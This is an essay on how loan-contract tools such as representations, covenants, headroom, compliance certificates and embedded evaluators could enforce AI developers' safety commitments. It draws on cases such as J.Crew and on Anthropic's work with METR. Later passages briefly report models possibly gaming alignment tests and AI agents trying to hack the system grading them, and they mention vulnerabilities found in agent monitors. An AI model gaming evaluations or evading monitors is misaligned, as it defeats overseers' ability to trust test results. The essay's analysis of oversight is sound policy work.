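Suppose the developer tests a new model in January for its ability to help people make biological weapons. The testers work hard and in good faith and conclude that it is below the threshold. In February the developer releases the model without extra safeguards and draws the second $5 billion. In March users find a way to prompt it that takes it well past the threshold. Whether the developer is in default depends on what it signed in February.

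The developer made a flat representation: "No covered model has reached a capability threshold." This was false because the model already had the ability, even though nobody had found it. The banks could treat the error as an event of default, subject to any time allowed for correcting it. Adding safeguards might not correct it, since the model would still have the ability. If the users relied on a tool that came out in March, the developer's best defence might be that nobody could have brought out the ability in February. The contract should therefore specify which tools and methods the threshold covers.

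A developer facing this clause would test more thoroughly, because it would be liable for a false statement even if it didn't know the statement was false. It might also put safeguards on any model that came close to the threshold, the buffer recommended by the Carnegie Endowment primer. Or it might refuse to sign, because a disagreement between experts, like the one between METR and Anthropic over the July models, could become a dispute over billions of dollars.

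If the developer qualified its representation with "to its knowledge", the statement was true, and the banks have no remedy for the February drawing. They could refuse a later drawing, since the developer could no longer truthfully repeat the statement. But the qualifier gives the developer a reason to look less hard for problems and, under a definition of knowledge like CoreWeave's, to keep its testers' doubts from senior officers. A lender could reduce both incentives by including the head of evaluations among the people whose knowledge counts, and by treating those people as knowing whatever they would have learned from a reasonable inquiry.

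In a **process-based representation**, the developer vouches for how it did the work: "We tested each covered model under the attached protocol, in good faith and with due care, and have reported all the results." Lenders already accept something like this for forecasts. SpaceX's banks required only good faith and reasonable assumptions, and some contracts in the Law Insider database add "due care".

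The developer would be in default only if its testing fell short, so the parties would argue about whether it had made enough effort. If the users' trick had appeared in a well-known paper the previous autumn, the testers' failure to try it would look careless. The developer would therefore document more, including the prompts its testers tried and the hours they spent, which would help anyone checking the work. But testers might then focus on completing the record, and once they had finished the protocol, they would have little contractual reason to follow up an odd result.

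An evaluation is partly like a set of accounts and partly like a forecast. "The model answered 40% of these questions correctly" reports something that happened, so a developer can reasonably give an unqualified representation that it is true. "The model can't give novices meaningful help" is closer to a prediction about what a very large number of users will manage to get out of it. This suggests an unqualified representation for the results and a process-based one for the conclusion. An honest mistake in the conclusion would then not put the developer in default, so the contract also needs a covenant to add safeguards or withdraw the model once someone finds that it can give such help.

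### Whether strict representations discourage testing

A developer that could lose a $10 billion loan over a test result might feel the kind of pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic, and might run fewer tests or keep outside researchers away from its models.

Invented numbers help show when this would happen. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability. Quick tests would catch it 50% of the time, and thorough tests, which cost $5 million more, would catch it 90% of the time. If the developer finds the ability, it pays $50 million for safeguards. If the developer misses the ability and users find it, a default under a flat representation costs the developer $200 million.

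Thorough testing cuts the chance of a miss from 10% to 2%. Under an unqualified representation, this saves the developer $16 million on average. The tests cost $5 million, and they make the developer eight percentage points more likely to have to pay for safeguards, which adds $4 million on average. Thorough testing is therefore worth its total cost of $9 million. Under a knowledge-qualified representation, an honest miss doesn't put the developer in default, so thorough testing still costs $9 million but saves the developer nothing under the contract.

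So a strict representation can encourage testing before the developer signs, but only if users later find enough of the abilities that the tests missed. If they found only half, thorough testing would save just $8 million, and the developer would be better off with the quick tests.

The objection is stronger once the developer has signed. If testers had found the ability in January, the company could have added safeguards before making its February statement. Finding it in March shows that the statement was false, and the company then has to report its own default, so managers have little reason to order that test.

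The natural response is to pair the representation with a duty to test. If the developer must run specified tests on fixed dates, including after release, skipping one is itself a breach. The contract could also treat a developer more leniently if it reports an error it found itself than if users discover the error. SpaceX's thirty days are a starting point, although SpaceX would have had them no matter who found the error.

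A duty to test secures the number of tests much more reliably than their quality. Testers can run every required test half-heartedly and find nothing, so the promise of a "serious effort" is worth little unless someone outside the developer can examine how they did the work.

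## Affirmative and negative covenants

Affirmative covenants require the borrower to give the lender information and keep the business in working order, for example by insuring its property. Negative covenants prohibit specific actions that would leave less money for repayment. In an AI safety agreement, a duty to run tests on fixed dates is an affirmative covenant, and a promise not to release a model without safeguards is a negative one.

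### What lenders are guarding against

Suppose a bank has lent $50 million to a company with assets worth $80 million. If the shareholders pay themselves a $40 million dividend, which is called asset-stripping, only $40 million is left to cover the loan. The company could also borrow another $50 million from a second lender, which is called dilution. If it loses the new money, each lender gets $40 million if they rank equally, but the bank gets only $30 million if the second lender has first claim on the assets. Finally, the company could engage in risk-shifting by gambling with the money, as in the earlier example of the $100 million in cash.

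Lenders limit asset-stripping and dilution directly, by restricting dividends, asset sales, new debt and the pledging of assets. Risk-shifting is harder to restrict. Smith and Warner found that bond contracts did not extensively restrict what a company produced or invested in, because such restrictions would be expensive. Limits on dividends and borrowing indirectly discouraged some risk-shifting, because shareholders who can't take cash out or borrow more have more of their own money at stake and lose more if a gamble fails.

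A safety covenant would have to directly restrict what a company produces, for example by requiring it to hold back a model until it has safeguards. The lenders Smith and Warner studied mostly avoided such restrictions. Limiting dividends instead wouldn't make a developer much more careful about biological weapons, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Lenders do sometimes restrict a business directly, as when SpaceX promised not to sell Starlink, but a sale is easier to verify than whether a model has the promised safeguards.

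Covenants also have drawbacks. Mansi, Qi and Wald summarise Smith and Warner as arguing that the parties weigh the reduced conflict against the expense of negotiating and enforcing covenants and the borrower's lost flexibility. A company that can't take on debt may have to forgo building a worthwhile factory. An AI developer might have to hold back a harmless model, or delay an urgent security fix because the new version hasn't finished its tests. An exception for security fixes could prevent that delay, but a developer could interpret any exception too broadly.

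### Maintenance and incurrence tests

A company owes $10 billion and earned $3.0 billion in the past year, so its debt is 3.33 times its earnings. Its loan limits this ratio to 4.0. Earnings then fall to $2.4 billion and the ratio rises to 4.17, although the company hasn't borrowed any more.

If the limit is a maintenance test, the company has to meet it on every test date, usually the end of each quarter, so it is now in breach. *Financial Covenants in Private Credit Transactions* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley, describes these tests mainly as early warnings that get the two sides talking while the borrower can still fix the problem.

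If the limit is an incurrence test, the company has to meet it only when it takes a listed action, such as borrowing or paying a dividend. Lower earnings alone don't breach it. The company can stay at 4.17, or even at 6, as long as it keeps its other promises and makes its payments, but it can't borrow more.

Even that restriction can be weaker than it sounds, because borrowers usually calculate an incurrence test as if the planned deal had already happened. Suppose the company wants to borrow $2 billion to buy a rival that earns $400 million. The combined ratio would be 4.29, which is too high. But many loans let the borrower count the savings it expects from a merger. If it projects savings of $200 million, combined earnings rise to $3.0 billion and the ratio falls to exactly 4.0, so the company may borrow the $2 billion even though its own earnings have just dropped by a fifth.

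Lenders' choice between the two tests depends partly on how many lenders there are. Private credit funds, which lend in small groups and tend to keep their loans, still mostly insist on maintenance tests. *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions* (Buccola and Nini, 2024) reports that these tests have nearly disappeared since the 2008 financial crisis from large loans that banks sell in pieces to many investors. It links the looser terms to the growing number of lenders in each loan, which made renegotiation more costly. A maintenance test for AI safety would face the same difficulty, because the promisee would have to be ready to negotiate whenever the developer failed the test.

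### Headroom

Lenders set a maintenance limit so that the borrower breaches it well before running out of money. If the company in the example pays 8% interest, it owes $800 million a year, and earnings of $2.4 billion still cover that three times. Hendon and Anscombe (2023), in *Private Credit Deep Dives*, argue that an early breach lets lenders negotiate while the owners still have something to lose, and therefore a reason to put in more money. Without the limit, lenders may have to watch the business decline until it misses a payment.

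Headroom is how far earnings can fall short of the agreed forecast before the borrower is in breach. If the forecast was $3.0 billion, the company has headroom of about 17%, because it breaches once earnings drop below $2.5 billion. That is tight by market standards. Hendon and Anscombe put the traditional figure at 25% and say that almost all deals now allow at least 30%. With 30%, the limit would be about 4.76 and the company would still pass. Lenders call a loan with 35% or more "cov-loose". A borrower with too little headroom has to keep asking for amendments, while one with too much may run out of cash before it breaches anything.

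The buffer that the Carnegie Endowment primer recommended serves the same purpose for a dangerous capability as headroom in a loan covenant. Its size should depend on how fast the capability is growing and how long the developer needs to respond. Suppose testers consider a model dangerous if it scores 80 on a test, and a model still in training gains five points a month. The developer tests it every three months and needs two months to put safeguards in place. A model that scores just under the limit on one test could gain 15 points before the next and another 10 before the safeguards are ready, so the limit should be no higher than 55.

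This calculation assumes steady progress, but AI capabilities change much less steadily than earnings. Google's Deep Think update raised a reasoning score by more than 50 points, which would have exceeded this buffer. A contract could therefore require a new test after every major update as well as every three months.

### Definitions, exceptions and the J.Crew transfer

The company at 4.17 could pass its test without earning more. Lenders normally measure earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), then negotiate what else the borrower may add back. Adding back $150 million of one-off restructuring costs would alone lower the ratio to 3.92, or subtracting $500 million of cash from the company's debt would lower it to 3.96. Both adjustments are common, although lenders often cap them.

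A borrower can also avoid the test itself. Sidley describes loans that test leverage only when the borrower has drawn more than about 40% of its credit line. Under some of these loans, the borrower can escape a failed test by paying down the line after the test date but before it delivers its compliance certificate.

The best-known escape used exceptions and an unrestricted subsidiary, a company that the borrower owns but that the loan's covenants don't bind. By 2016 the clothing retailer J.Crew was close to default unless it could refinance $500 million of notes, on which the debt grew with every interest payment. Its most attractive asset was its trademarks, which it had already pledged to its senior lenders. Ayotte and Scully (2021), in *J. Crew, Nine West, and the Complexities of Financial Distress*, trace how it got them out:

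1. J.Crew hired a firm to value the trademarks, which put them at $347 million.
2. It combined two exceptions to its covenant against investments. One allowed $150 million of investments in certain subsidiaries and the other $100 million for general purposes, so it could move $250 million, or 72% of the trademarks' value, to a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. The covenants still bound this subsidiary, but it had not guaranteed the loan.
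3. A further exception, section 7.02(t), let such a subsidiary make investments that it financed with the proceeds of investments it had received. J.Crew read this as permission to pass the trademarks on to a new unrestricted subsidiary, out of the lenders' reach.

J.Crew then licensed the trademarks back so its shops could keep using them, and pledged them as security for new notes it offered to holders of its old notes, according to Torys' *The J.Crew “trap door” and its implications* (2019).

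Section 7.02(t) probably had an innocent purpose. Under the tax rules of the time, a foreign subsidiary that guaranteed its American parent's debt could create a tax bill. Companies therefore kept these subsidiaries out of the guarantee but wanted to be able to invest through them. Ayotte and Scully argue that even sophisticated parties can't foresee every way such clauses might combine. The contract ran to more than 87,000 words, and its section on investments alone had 21 exceptions and 32 cross-references.

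Lenders responded with "J.Crew blockers", clauses meant to prevent a repeat. Orrick's *A “Trap Door” Intact* (2020) found that most of them targeted J.Crew's particular moves and left open other ways to move valuable assets. Octus' *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of J.Crew Blockers* lists recurring defects. Some blockers apply only if the transfer would have a "Material Adverse Effect". Others stop the borrower from moving an asset to an unrestricted subsidiary but let it relabel the subsidiary that already holds the asset as unrestricted. Broader versions exist, but the law firm Cahill (2025) reported that new syndicated loans generally still lacked them.

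Buccola and Nini's study of more than 600 loan contracts from January 2016 to June 2022 gives mixed evidence on how well lenders close loopholes. About half the contracts allowed unrestricted subsidiaries, and that share hardly changed after J.Crew. Blockers for intellectual property became common only from late 2020, after several more companies had made similar transfers. But lenders reacted quickly to a different manoeuvre in 2020, when the mattress maker Serta Simmons got a majority of its lenders to let new debt rank ahead of the other lenders' loans. The share of new loans that blocked this rose from roughly 40% to about 85% in two years.

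Buccola and Nini infer that many lenders left the J.Crew route open because the flexibility was worth having. An unrestricted subsidiary can help a borrower develop a new business or raise emergency money without going bankrupt. This is consistent with Ayotte and Scully's account, because lenders may have missed the gap in 2014 and later decided to accept it. Lenders can charge a higher interest rate for that risk, but the public gets nothing for the risk that a developer will move a dangerous model where its promises don't apply, so there is much less reason to leave a similar gap in AI safety commitments.

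### Six covenants for an AI developer

The developer in the hypothetical $10 billion loan could make the following promises. Lenders use "maintenance" and "incurrence" for financial limits, but here the terms distinguish promises that bind all the time from those that bind only when the developer acts.

| Draft covenant | Kind | When it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the attached framework's tests on each covered model before release, and every three months while anyone is using it. | Affirmative | Incurrence before release, maintenance afterwards |
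| Keep the weights of covered models at the security level set out in the contract. | Affirmative | Maintenance |
| Report every serious safety incident to the agent within 72 hours of discovering it. | Affirmative | Maintenance |
| Do not release a model past a capability threshold, keep it available or use it internally without the listed safeguards. | Negative | Incurrence at release, maintenance during use |
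| Do not let an affiliate or partner hold a covered model, a copy of one or a model trained on its outputs unless that company has signed the same promises. | Negative | Incurrence |
| Do not loosen the attached framework without the lenders' consent. | Negative | Incurrence |

The release covenant needs both kinds of test. In the earlier example, the developer's honest January tests missed an ability that users found in March. If the developer had promised only to check the test results before release, it would have kept its promise and could go on selling the model. Under the maintenance version, it would have to add the safeguards or withdraw the model. The maintenance version doesn't work for a developer that publishes its weights, because the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. The contract would have to demand a much larger buffer before such a release.

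The same covenant should cover internal use, because a developer can use a model for its own coding and research long before it sells access. If the covenant applied only to release, the developer could use a model that exceeds the threshold inside the company indefinitely.

The covenant on affiliates is a J.Crew blocker. Suppose the loan lets the developer share weights with a group company for testing, and lets group companies pass on what they receive to research partners. Both exceptions are sensible, but together they could let the model reach a partner that had made no commitments. That partner could then release the model and sell the developer access to it. The draft therefore prohibits this result, whichever exceptions the developer uses. It also uses the word "hold" because a ban on transfers might not cover copies. J.Crew had to give up its trademarks to move them, whereas a developer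 can copy a model's weights and keep the original. A subsidiary that only builds data centres could stay outside the covenant, which would preserve some of the flexibility that borrowers value.

The covenant on amendments must specify whose consent is required. If a bare majority of the banks can agree to a weaker framework, the developer might pay them a fee to do so, much as Serta Simmons offered a favoured majority better terms. After that deal, many lenders began to require every lender's consent before a loan could lose its repayment priority. The share of loans with such a clause rose from about 10% before the deal to about 70% by mid-2022. The same rule could protect the capability thresholds, while a majority could approve routine changes to test schedules.

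All six promises depend on the definition of "covered model". Early rules used the computing power used in a model's initial training, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. Its own definition covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks. That definition adjusts as models improve, but in a loan agreement it would release a dangerous model from the covenants once the model fell more than a year behind. The paper also notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous despite poor general scores. A safer definition would include any model that had ever qualified, along with specialised models in listed fields such as virology.

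### Measuring a capability

A leverage covenant works because both sides can calculate the ratio of debt to EBITDA. Accounting rules standardize net income, the starting point for EBITDA, but the parties negotiate the adjustments. They agree on the formula before the loan is funded, and it usually still makes sense a year later. When the ratio doesn't suit the business, lenders may use another measure, such as a minimum level of recurring revenue for young software companies with little profit.

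Dangerous capability has no comparable starting figure. Better prompts or tools can raise a model's score without any change to the model, and a test becomes useless once most models pass it. The thresholds are also often incomplete. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers for failing to specify, for example, whether a model's ability to automate an attack is judged with a novice or an expert using it. A bank couldn't test compliance with a covenant as vague as the policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), under which some capabilities might need stronger safeguards, although the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present".

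The contract could define the threshold by a fixed number, a named outside standard, or a duty of reasonable care. Suppose the parties sign in January, when the developer's model scores 35% on the best available biology exam. By July, better prompting has raised the same model's score to 70%. Researchers have also found by then that scores on the exam predict little about laboratory work, and they have published a harder test of experimental planning, on which the model does badly.

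If the contract set a **fixed number**, say 50% on the exam, the developer would now have to add safeguards because of a test that experts no longer trust. The banks would probably waive the breach, and after a few such waivers nobody would take the limit seriously. The opposite error is worse, since a model might score under 50% and still be very good at planning experiments. A developer can also train a model to do well on a particular test without making it safer. The advantage of a number is that both sides can check it quickly and have less to argue about, though xAI still argued about which models its limit covered.

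With a **named outside standard**, the developer promises to follow the current test protocol of a body such as a government institute or METR. If that body had adopted the new test by July, the developer would be in compliance, and neither side would have chosen the test to suit itself. But the standard must be sound. *Toward Risk Thresholds* warns that many frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems, so each small increase in danger can look acceptable. OpenAI avoided this in its biology threshold by comparing models with the tools available in 2021. A loan should likewise fix a baseline, even if it lets the tests change.

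If a new accounting rule would alter a leverage ratio, many loan agreements let the parties keep using the old rule until they agree on an adjustment. This would be a poor default for safety tests, because testers often replace a test when it has stopped working. A new testing protocol should instead apply automatically after a short notice period, and the developer should have a right to object if it thinks the body has made a mistake.

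A duty of **reasonable care** would require the developer to do what a careful developer would do, given what was known at the time. It adapts immediately to new evidence and covers dangers that nobody thought to list. But the banks might not learn whether the developer had broken it until experts had argued the matter in court, and few banks would call in $10 billion on a contested judgement. Only a handful of comparable developers exist, and if courts judged care by their normal practice, the duty would weaken whenever they all skipped the same precaution.

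Fixed numbers work best for promises about things people can count, such as days between tests, hours spent on prompting or hours before reporting an incident. An outside standard works best for capability thresholds, and reasonable care works best for dangers the contract doesn't name.

The parties would still need a rule for when the outside body closes, or falls so far behind that its tests no longer distinguish between models. A cautious rule would treat any new model as past the threshold until the parties agreed on a replacement test. A developer would resist this, since slow negotiations could delay a release that everyone considered safe. Having the rule expire after ninety days would limit the delay, but it would also give the developer a reason to wait out the period rather than agree to a new test.

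## Monitoring and the discovery of a breach

A lender usually learns about a broken covenant from the borrower, often through the quarterly compliance certificate. For the company in the earlier example, the certificate would show debt of $10 billion, earnings of $3.0 billion, a ratio of 3.33 and a limit of 4.0. The bank can recalculate the ratio and trace the debt and earnings figures to the accounts that came with the certificate. The officer who signs the certificate also states that there is no default or describes any that exists.

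Once a year, an outside accounting firm audits the company's accounts. It tests samples of transactions, asks banks to confirm balances, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances. It doesn't normally review the covenants, but the numbers in the certificate come from the accounts, so they are reliable only if the accounts are.

Between reports, the borrower has to report its own defaults. Borrowers do this surprisingly often, partly because a manager who knowingly signs a false certificate risks a fraud claim. SpaceX, for example, reported the three breaches that its lenders waived. Lenders can also inspect the borrower, usually on reasonable notice and only a limited number of times a year unless there is a default.

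Credit agreements commonly provide that the agent need not look for defaults, may rely on the documents it receives, and doesn't count as knowing about a default until someone notifies it in writing. The agent passes the certificate on to the lenders, who each decide whether to read it closely.

### Why one party should do the monitoring

Suppose fifty banks hold equal shares of a loan, and a $1 million investigation would save them $10 million in total. Each bank would gain only $200,000, so none will pay for the investigation alone. If all fifty investigated separately, they would spend $50 million to learn the same thing.

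Douglas Diamond's 1984 paper *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* explains why lenders might have one party monitor for all of them. Delegation is worthwhile if the cost of monitoring once, plus the cost of making sure the monitor does its job, is less than both the cost of every lender monitoring separately and the loss if nobody monitors. For example, suppose 50 lenders would each spend $1 million to monitor a borrower, and would together lose $10 million if nobody did. Delegation is then worthwhile as long as making sure the monitor does its job costs less than $9 million.

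D is the difficult term, because someone has to monitor the monitor. In Diamond's model the monitor is a bank that promises its depositors a fixed payment and lends their money to many independent firms. If it lent to only one firm and lost the money, depositors couldn't tell whether it had monitored poorly or been unlucky. But suppose it lends to 1,000 firms, of which 5% fail even under careful monitoring. It can expect about 50 failures, so it can promise depositors an amount it will almost always be able to pay if it monitors carefully. If it neglects monitoring and 200 firms fail, it can't pay and is penalised. Depositors therefore don't need to check individual loans, and D per loan shrinks towards zero as the number of loans grows.

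The argument for a single monitor is at least as strong for AI as for loans, since fifty organizations can't each examine an unreleased model and no developer would let them. But Diamond's way of keeping the monitor honest doesn't carry over. An evaluator can't spread its work across a thousand leading developers, because there are only a handful, and unlike a bank, it has no deposits to repay if it misses something. Its reputation has to be the main thing keeping it honest, which makes its independence and its freedom to publish much more important.

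### What Anthropic reports about itself

The closest AI counterpart to periodic accounts is the Risk Report that Anthropic promises every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each report must describe the company's position on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the risks significantly exceed those it has already covered. Because the 30 days start with Anthropic's own determination, a slow decision delays the analysis.

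The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. This process is weaker than a compliance certificate, because the two officers approve an overall judgement about risk and nobody certifies that the company has kept each promise. The reports do have one useful feature of a certificate, because Anthropic must describe noteworthy cases where its safeguards departed from those in the last report.

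Outside reviewers get a private version of the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the report's reasoning and whether its redactions are justified. Anthropic must hold such a review only when a report on its most capable models is heavily redacted or when the trust asks for a review.

The depth of these reviews varies a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but made no redactions. METR also had extensive non-public data for its review of the section on automated research.

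Comparing the public and private versions revealed a difference that outsiders could not have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

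Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress, so readers had good reason to want to know how close the number was to doubling. The public sentence may well have been accurate, but under the draft representation about public reports, the banks could still ask whether leaving out the uncertainty made it misleading.

Employees are another source of information. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. The company "may" also tell the public. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes two more channels, an emergency alert system and a forum for general concerns. All of these channels go to people inside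 the company, although Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

### The embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whatever its competitors did.

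Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, though Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. A favourable response does not settle who the evaluators would be or what they could see. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

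Anthropic named its first evaluator within days. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

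Anthropic then began giving a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and talking to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

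METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them. Syzov (2026), in an article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

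The first large result shows how much depends on those redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised METR.

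Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the full report. In its reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

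In his follow-up essay at the end of November, Amodei wrote that work with embedded evaluators had begun, and proposed that legislation provide for them. He said Anthropic hoped to formalise its voluntary steps over time. The company has given itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### A reporting calendar for the hypothetical loan

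The developer with the $10 billion loan would have the following obligations to its banks. The "evaluator" is an outside team that the banks appoint to work inside the developer.

| What the banks receive | Who signs or sends it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety compliance certificate, with test results and workings | Chief executive and head of evaluations | Before each release, and every three months |
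| List of all covered models, including those in internal use only | Head of research | With each certificate |
| Risk report, with the unredacted version going to the evaluator | Chief executive | Every six months |
| Opinion on the risk report and recent certificates | Evaluator | Within 30 days of each risk report |
| Audit of security and testing procedures | Outside auditor | Within 120 days of each year end |
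| Notice of a known or suspected theft of model weights | Head of security | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Notice of any other serious safety incident | Head of safety | Within 72 hours of discovery |
| Notice that a model has reached a capability threshold | Head of evaluations | Within two business days of the test result |
| Notice of any default | Chief financial officer | Within three business days of discovery |
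| Notice that the developer has refused access or withheld records | Evaluator | Within five business days |

A notice sent within a day can't contain much, so the contract should accept a short statement of what the developer knows and require a fuller account later. The notice period for a threshold starts at the test result, because a developer allowed to wait for its own formal determination might take months to make it. The evaluator writes directly to the agent so the developer can't edit or delay bad news.

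The certificate would include the calculations behind it, as a financial one does. It might report that a model scored 49 on the agreed test against a limit of 55, that 84 days had passed since the last test against a maximum of 92, and that testers had spent 310 hours on prompting against a minimum of 250. The banks could check each comparison but would not know whether the score of 49 was accurate.

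To find out, the evaluator would rerun a sample of the tests, much as an auditor samples transactions. It would need to know exactly what the developer had tested, including the harness, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that a weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one. The certificate should therefore identify the harness as well as the model.

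### Problems that auditors of accounts don't have

Auditing a company's debt doesn't change the debt, but a model may behave better when it is being tested. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it's hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has simply learned in training to game them. Models may also interfere with the tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems and, by Amodei's account, tried to hack the system that was grading them.

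The best available approach is to rely less on test scores and more on evidence the model had little chance to shape. An evaluator inside the company can check whether the training data contained material resembling the tests, compare earlier versions of the model, and read logs of its ordinary work, though none of these checks is conclusive. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing standards, sets out four levels of assurance and reserves the highest for continuous checks that would hold up against deception. Until evaluators can run such checks, the contract could treat a test as overdue if the evaluator can't tell whether its result is genuine.

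Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk about auditing, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This seems right about today's risk reports. It is also a reason to start with a certificate, which would force the developer to make some such claims, even if only about test dates and hours of prompting.

Models in internal use are harder to monitor because there are no customers to notice problems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside evaluator, assess the risks from AI agents inside their companies. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

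An evaluator can only assess the models it knows about. It could check the developer's list of models against records of computing use, as an auditor checks stock against invoices. The developer would need to explain any large training run that doesn't match a model on the list. A small but dangerous model, or one the developer had copied from elsewhere, might not show up in those records.

Many ordinary credit agreements also let a borrower withhold trade secrets from inspectors. This is a minor limitation for a bank, which doesn't need the recipe for a soft drink to check a debt ratio. In AI, the trade secrets are often the evidence an evaluator needs, and the problem may be growing. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, METR found five redactions and thought that disclosing the removed passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding.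 Eight months later, redactions covered most of the best evidence in the study of research speed.

In the hypothetical loan, the evaluator would see everything but give the banks only its conclusions, as Diamond's argument recommends. The banks probably shouldn't hold the details, since they may also lend to the developer's rivals. Evaluators can protect secrets fairly well if they plan for it. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with researchers on the most sensitive projects using codenames for unreleased models. To check the evaluator's work, the banks could give a second team the same access for a few weeks each year. This would solve the banks' problem better than the parliamentary committee's, because the public would still have to take both teams' word for it.

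Anthropic argues that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR comes fairly close to this standard, since it runs on donations and took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Accenture is a harder case, because its business includes helping companies adopt AI and it is building a large evaluation practice alongside the developer it evaluates. These ties give the firm a reason to keep Anthropic's goodwill, though they don't make its findings wrong.

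Borrowers pay their own auditors, so payment by the developer need not disqualify an evaluator. After the Enron accounting scandal, American law gave a committee of independent directors control over hiring and paying a listed company's auditor, and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The loan could go further by having the banks choose the evaluator and giving them alone the power to dismiss it, with the developer paying a fixed fee through the agent. But an evaluator that needs access to five or six developers has a reason not to offend any of them even if it works for free, so the contract should guarantee access for a fixed term.

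### Access without power

METR found that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. An evaluator with such a finding can currently publish it, subject to redaction, and hope that the company, the press or a government responds. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens next. An evaluator is unlike a bank supervisor in this respect, because the supervisor works for a regulator that can fine a bank or order it to change.

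An auditor can't demand repayment of a loan, but loan agreements often attach consequences to its opinion. Many require accounts without a "going concern" warning, which states that the company may not survive the next year. If the auditor includes one, the borrower has failed to deliver the accounts it promised, and the lenders may get their remedies. Lenders to large construction projects go further. They often appoint an independent engineer, at the borrower's expense, and release each payment only after the engineer certifies that the work is on track.

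The hypothetical loan could take terms from both. The banks wouldn't have to pay out the second $5 billion without a recent clean opinion from the evaluator. A written finding that a certificate was materially wrong would count as a default and start any period the developer had to put things right. The opinion requirement has no effect once the developer has drawn all the money, so a developer that expected trouble would draw early.

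The power to trigger a default can also reduce an evaluator's access to information. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, but they might talk much less freely if a casual remark could trigger a $10 billion default. The contract should therefore attach consequences only to the evaluator's formal written opinion, after the developer has had a few days to correct factual errors. Even then, the evaluator may hesitate. Auditors are sometimes reluctant to issue a going-concern warning because the warning can itself bring the company down, and an evaluator whose opinion could trigger a $10 billion default would have a similar reason to call the evidence unclear.

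## Notice, cure periods and waiver

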